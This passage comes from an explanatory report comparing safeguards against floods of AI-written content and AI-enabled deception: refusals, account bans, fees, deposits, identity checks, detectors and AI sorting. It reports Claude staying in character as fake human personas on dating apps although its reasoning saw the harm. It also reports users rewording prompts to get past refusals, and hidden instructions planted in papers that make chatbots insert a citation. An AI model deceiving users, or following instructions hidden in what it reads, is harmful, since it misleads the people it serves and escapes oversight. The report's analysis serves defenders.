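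| AI-text detector | Whether AI wrote the text | Little, once useful items also involve AI | Little | Wrongly flagged writers |
| AI label | Knowledge that AI made an item | Some, if software filters by it | Mixed | Honest publishers |
| Sorting by AI | Handling cost | Reduces it if capacity grows faster than arrivals | Some, but senders can adapt | Senders of good items that it rejects |
| Confirmation by a second route | Belief before a payment | None | Strong when the caller poses as a real person | Staff who make the calls |
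| Fact-check | Belief in one claim | None, and floods overload it | Reduces belief among those who see it | Fact-checkers |
| Training to spot manipulation | Readers' judgment | None | Small, with a risk of general distrust | Readers and honest publishers |

The last column matters because the burden of a safeguard often falls on people who didn't cause the harm. Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users still have to deal with its errors and paperwork. For example, arXiv's cap hinders a student with three thesis chapters more than a paper mill with many submitters.

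### Refusals and account bans

AI companies can intervene before an item reaches anyone. They train their models to refuse some requests, and they close the accounts of people who break their rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful by itself. A Russian-speaking user who was running propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources. In Malaysia, the operator of a commercial election-manipulation platform responded to refusals by softening the wording and continued the same project.

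Most requests used to produce a flood of content give a model little reason to refuse. One user in Kenya asked for political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and any pleased customer could have written them individually. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude mostly gave the operation "volume and the appearance of authenticity". The user did ask for posts that looked like spontaneous public comment, which was a warning sign, but a more careful user could have left that out.

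OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes an even simpler high-volume operation. A marketing company in the Philippines generated thousands of comments, typically up to ten words long, and wrote in its prompts that its aim on Facebook was to inundate the comment sections. No comment the investigators found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or building a website.

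When the harm comes from volume alone, even the full pattern of requests from one account looks innocent. A job applicant asks for a cover letter, a scientist asks for clearer English, and a security researcher asks for a scan of some code. The volume comes from thousands of people who each send a few items, so an AI company could examine every account and find no abuse. If its model refused such requests, it would also refuse the people whose accurate reports have made curl safer.

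Deception can also be hard to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, while Claude played over 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of at most about 94 each. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, although they told Claude never to admit that it was automated. Anthropic found the deception "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few sampled conversations, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it stayed in character anyway.

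Bans fit these cases better because investigators can compare many requests and check where the output went. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one account, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The agency's system had rewritten the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic banned the account before the sites attracted many real readers.

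But banned users often come back. The Philippine company tried several times to return, and a user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news stories. Others can switch to an open model on their own computers, where no company can ban them.

It is hard to tell how much harm the bans prevented. Most of the operations Anthropic describes had small audiences. The company may have caught them early, or they might never have found readers even without the bans, as the evidence on reach suggests. AI companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign that tried to amplify Americans' existing worries about energy prices and data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts.

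Some operations depend on AI so little that a ban would hardly weaken them. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on a fake institute's website were copied from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes another Russian front, a research centre whose unsuspecting employees in Latin America wrote much of its material themselves.

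The Iranian campaign that OpenAI announced at the same time achieved more through deception than through volume. Its mass-produced comments drew little attention, but seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Editors could have prevented this by checking their freelancers' identities, regardless of how much of the text ChatGPT had polished.

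### Fees and refundable deposits

A fee raises the cost of sending an item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The AI conference IJCAI introduced one for its 2026 meeting. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) sets a fee of $100 per submission, waived if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission. The conference spends the money on its reviewers.

If a supervisor is an author on ten papers, all ten incur the fee, a total of $1,000. Co-authors can get around arXiv's cap by taking turns as submitter, but they can't avoid the fee that way because the rule covers every author. However, a student with a single paper also incurs the fee if the supervisor has another one.

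The $100 fee is small compared with a paper's value to someone's career, especially if several authors split it. It is also small compared with the cost of reviewing. If three reviewers each spend four hours on a paper, the fee comes to about $8 an hour. It may therefore discourage papers with little chance of acceptance, but it will not pay for much more reviewing. IJCAI has promised to assess the results.

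A flat fee is the same for good and bad items. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) point out that a tax on messages can block valuable ones and still let harmful ones through. They propose an "attention bond" instead, in which the recipient sets an amount that a stranger must put at risk to deliver a first message. The recipient can keep the money if the message wasted their time, or return it.

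A refundable deposit uses what senders know about their own messages. If the deposit is B and the sender has a probability p of getting it back, the expected cost is B(1 − p). Suppose curl asked for $50 and returned it for every useful report. Someone whose reports are useful 5 percent of the time would expect to lose $47.50 on each one, compared with $5 for someone whose reports are useful 90 percent of the time. The deposit would give careless reporters a strong reason to check their reports first, without curl needing a rule about AI.

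According to an earlier draft, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), the bond can in some cases leave recipients better off than a perfect filter that costs nothing. A perfect filter would block an advertisement that wastes 50 cents' worth of a reader's time, but an advertiser who badly wants to reach that reader could pay them a $2 bond, leaving them $1.50 ahead. A related model in *Information Congestion* suggests that making messages more expensive to send may improve their average quality, so that people examine more of them.

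Deposits give a recipient who may keep the money a reason to call good messages worthless. Someone also has to handle the payments and refunds, which was one of Stenberg's objections to charging curl's reporters. And deposits do little against a flood of accurate messages. Nearly three fifths of curl's reports in 2026 described a real vulnerability or bug, so most senders would get their money back and could keep sending.

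How well a per-message fee deters deception depends on how much each message earns. In the phishing example, a message that cost 10 cents to produce made an average profit of $1.90, so a fee would have to exceed $1.90 to make the scheme unprofitable. No plausible fee would deter someone who hopes to steal $25 million from one company.

Astroturfing is more sensitive to price. Broadband for America's campaign paid about 49 cents for each fake comment to the FCC, so a charge of $1 per comment would have tripled its cost, from $4.2 million to $12.7 million. But the charge would also discourage genuine citizens from commenting, especially those with the least money.

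### Identity checks

A limit of two papers or three pull requests restricts a person only if that person has one account. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to solve this problem. A trusted body, such as a government, would issue one credential to each person. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their identity, and websites could not use it to link the holder's activity across sites.

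If GitHub required such a credential, a contributor to DataFusion who had opened twelve pull requests under four names would be limited to three. Curl's bans would also last longer. But the credential would not reduce the number of honest senders, since the many thousands of people who submitted papers to arXiv in October could all pass the check.

People can also lend their identity to a deception. The dating-app studio hired gig workers and mixed them in with the AI personas, at a ratio of about one worker to three personas. The workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which convinced users that the apps were authentic. Because the workers were real people, each could have obtained a personhood credential honestly.

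Proof of personhood does not address the Arup fraud, because the criminals were people. The finance worker needed to know whether the caller was his chief financial officer, and he would have found out by calling a number the company already had. A confirmation code sent to the named person guards against letters written in other people's names by checking whether that person agreed.

Identity checks also harm people who do nothing wrong. Whistleblowers and dissidents may have good reasons to hide their names, and a database of verified identities attracts thieves. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and in 2012 the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down. Credentials that show only that the holder is a person would reduce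 the risk of exposure, if the issuer protects its own records.

### AI-text detectors

The best detectors now make few mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, a large improvement on the detector that OpenAI once trained. OpenAI's detector labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, according to a company statement quoted in Schneier's *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023).

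Detection results still depend on settings. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detector's default setting gave 28.2 percent of the papers the maximum AI score, but analyzing them in windows of 100 words put only 12.7 percent in the high-confidence group. The choice of method therefore changed the number of papers under suspicion by about 150.

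Many rules allow some AI help and forbid the rest, and detectors are weaker at telling the two apart. In a test on 50,156 peer reviews, commercial detectors caught most of the fully AI-written reviews but also mistook some that AI had only polished for fully AI-written ones. A reviewer who followed the rules could therefore be accused of breaking them. Wang and colleagues also cite particular concern about false flags on people who write English as a second language.

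Detectors miss generated text as well. He and Govindan's method caught none of the sites they made with the newest models. Writers can also test their text on a detector in advance. Fortune (2025) explains that a detector has to be publicly available to be useful, which makes it easier to evade.

Even a detector that never erred would be the wrong safeguard against most of these harms, because accurate bug reports to curl and many honest letters to officials now involve AI too. At *Organization Science*, papers with high AI scores tended to be weaker, so a detector could still help an editor decide what to read first, at least until models write better.

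An organisation that forbids AI for a task can test for the forbidden behaviour directly, as ICML's organisers did by hiding text in papers. In one study that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers hid an instruction for chatbots to add a random citation to their reviews, and the citation appeared in an average of 98.6 percent of AI-written reviews. Such a citation is much better evidence of AI use than writing style, although a reviewer who knows about the instruction can remove it before pasting the paper into a chatbot.

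### Sorting by AI and the contest that nobody wins

In February 2026, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* that institutions cannot win against AI-written text by trying to detect it. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-made. Many senders seemed to have pasted its guidelines into a chatbot. The magazine later reopened submissions and says it can tell human stories from AI ones well enough, but Sanders and Schneier doubt that anyone can keep doing so.

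Schneier and Sanders argue from the fact that both sides use the same technology. Each improvement in detection gives senders something to adapt to, and good models run on a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Outlets that want only human writing would have to accept work only from authors they trust. They concede that this has a downside. It would disadvantage newcomers in the same way that approved-contributor lists do in open-source software.

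In the essay, Schneier and Sanders also temper their pessimism by noting that receivers can use AI too. Courts use it to sort filings, and employers use it to read applications. A receiver needs to know only whether an item deserves attention, not who wrote it. AAAI's system reviewed every paper it received, regardless of how many AI had helped to write. Schneier and Sanders expect no permanent advantage from such tools but think institutions should use them anyway.

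Sorting software saves less work when more of the items are useful. Suppose it passes 90 percent of useful items and 30 percent of useless ones. If five items in every 100 are useful, people have to read 33 instead of 100. If 59 are useful, roughly the share at curl in 2026, they have to read about 65. The software would also reject a tenth of the useful items, which at curl would mean leaving about eight of this year's vulnerabilities in the code.

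Checking is also harder to automate than writing. Wang and colleagues report a 2025 test in which AI models had to find 91 known errors in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1 percent of them, and at best 6.1 percent of the errors a model flagged were real, or about 15 false alarms for every real error. Newer models probably do better, since participants in AAAI's pilot rated its AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors. In a later experiment, 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams that used it as an assistant scored 91 percent, and AI-led teams scored about 37 percent.

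Receivers can reduce their work by asking senders for evidence that is quick to check. In another study in the survey, auditors of research papers were right 55 percent of the time with the paper alone and 82 percent when they also had the code, logs and records of how it ran. Curl's maintainers benefit in the same way when a reporter supplies an example they can run. Asking for evidence also makes sending harder for people who have nothing real to show, though AI can invent a log, as it did in the report Stenberg dissected.

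Senders will adapt to sorting software as they do to detectors. In one experiment, researchers used an AI reviewer's comments to rewrite papers without changing their evidence. The rewriting succeeded in 75.1 percent of attempts and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Authors would have a strong reason to rewrite papers this way if software alone decided what to reject, so the receiver's gain from sorting software is safest when a person makes the final decision on items that matter.

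Schneier and Sanders would judge uses of AI by who gains power from them. The same tool can help a citizen describe an experience to a legislator or help a lobbyist write as a thousand invented citizens. They want everyone to have the writing help that rich people have always been able to buy, and they want institutions to concentrate on fraud. Their approach works well for deception but, as they acknowledge, doesn't solve the volume problem, because honest people with better tools will also send more letters.

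### Fact-checks and training

Fact-checks reduce false belief among people who see them. The political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But a fact-checker may need a day to refute a claim that someone invented in a minute, so a large number of false claims creates a backlog like curl's. Operation Overload exploited this problem with its requests to newsrooms.

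Fact-checkers can protect their capacity by choosing which claims to check. More than half of the AI-related falsehoods that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed had little or no potential for harm. A fact-checker who asked early whether enough people believed a claim, and whether they could act on it, might have skipped many of those. Fact-checks help little against payment fraud because the victim usually sends the money before anyone outside the conversation knows about the claim.

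One form of training, called inoculation, teaches people to recognise common tricks, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, before they meet them. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed short videos of this kind as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers asked within a day were about five percentage points more likely to identify the trick in an example than people who had not seen the videos. The gain is modest, but each video lasts only a minute or two and can reach millions of people.

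Teaching people to recognise misinformation is useful only if they still believe what is true. In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed experiments on games that teach players how misinformation works. They found that the games made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, without making them better at telling true news from false.

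This side effect could outweigh the benefit, because most news people see is true. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and believes 80 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. If training lowers both rates by five percentage points, the reader believes 0.25 fewer false stories and 4.75 fewer true ones. The review that Simon and Altay cite found that people were already too sceptical of true news. More scepticism also helps politicians who want to dismiss a genuine recording.

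Training in a specific procedure avoids much of this problem. An accountant who always calls back on a known number does not have to distrust the chief executive or judge whether a voice sounds real. Voters cannot check a news story this way. Their closest substitute is a source with a good record, but a general warning about fakes can reduce trust in that source too. This happened among readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, although they visited the site more often afterwards.
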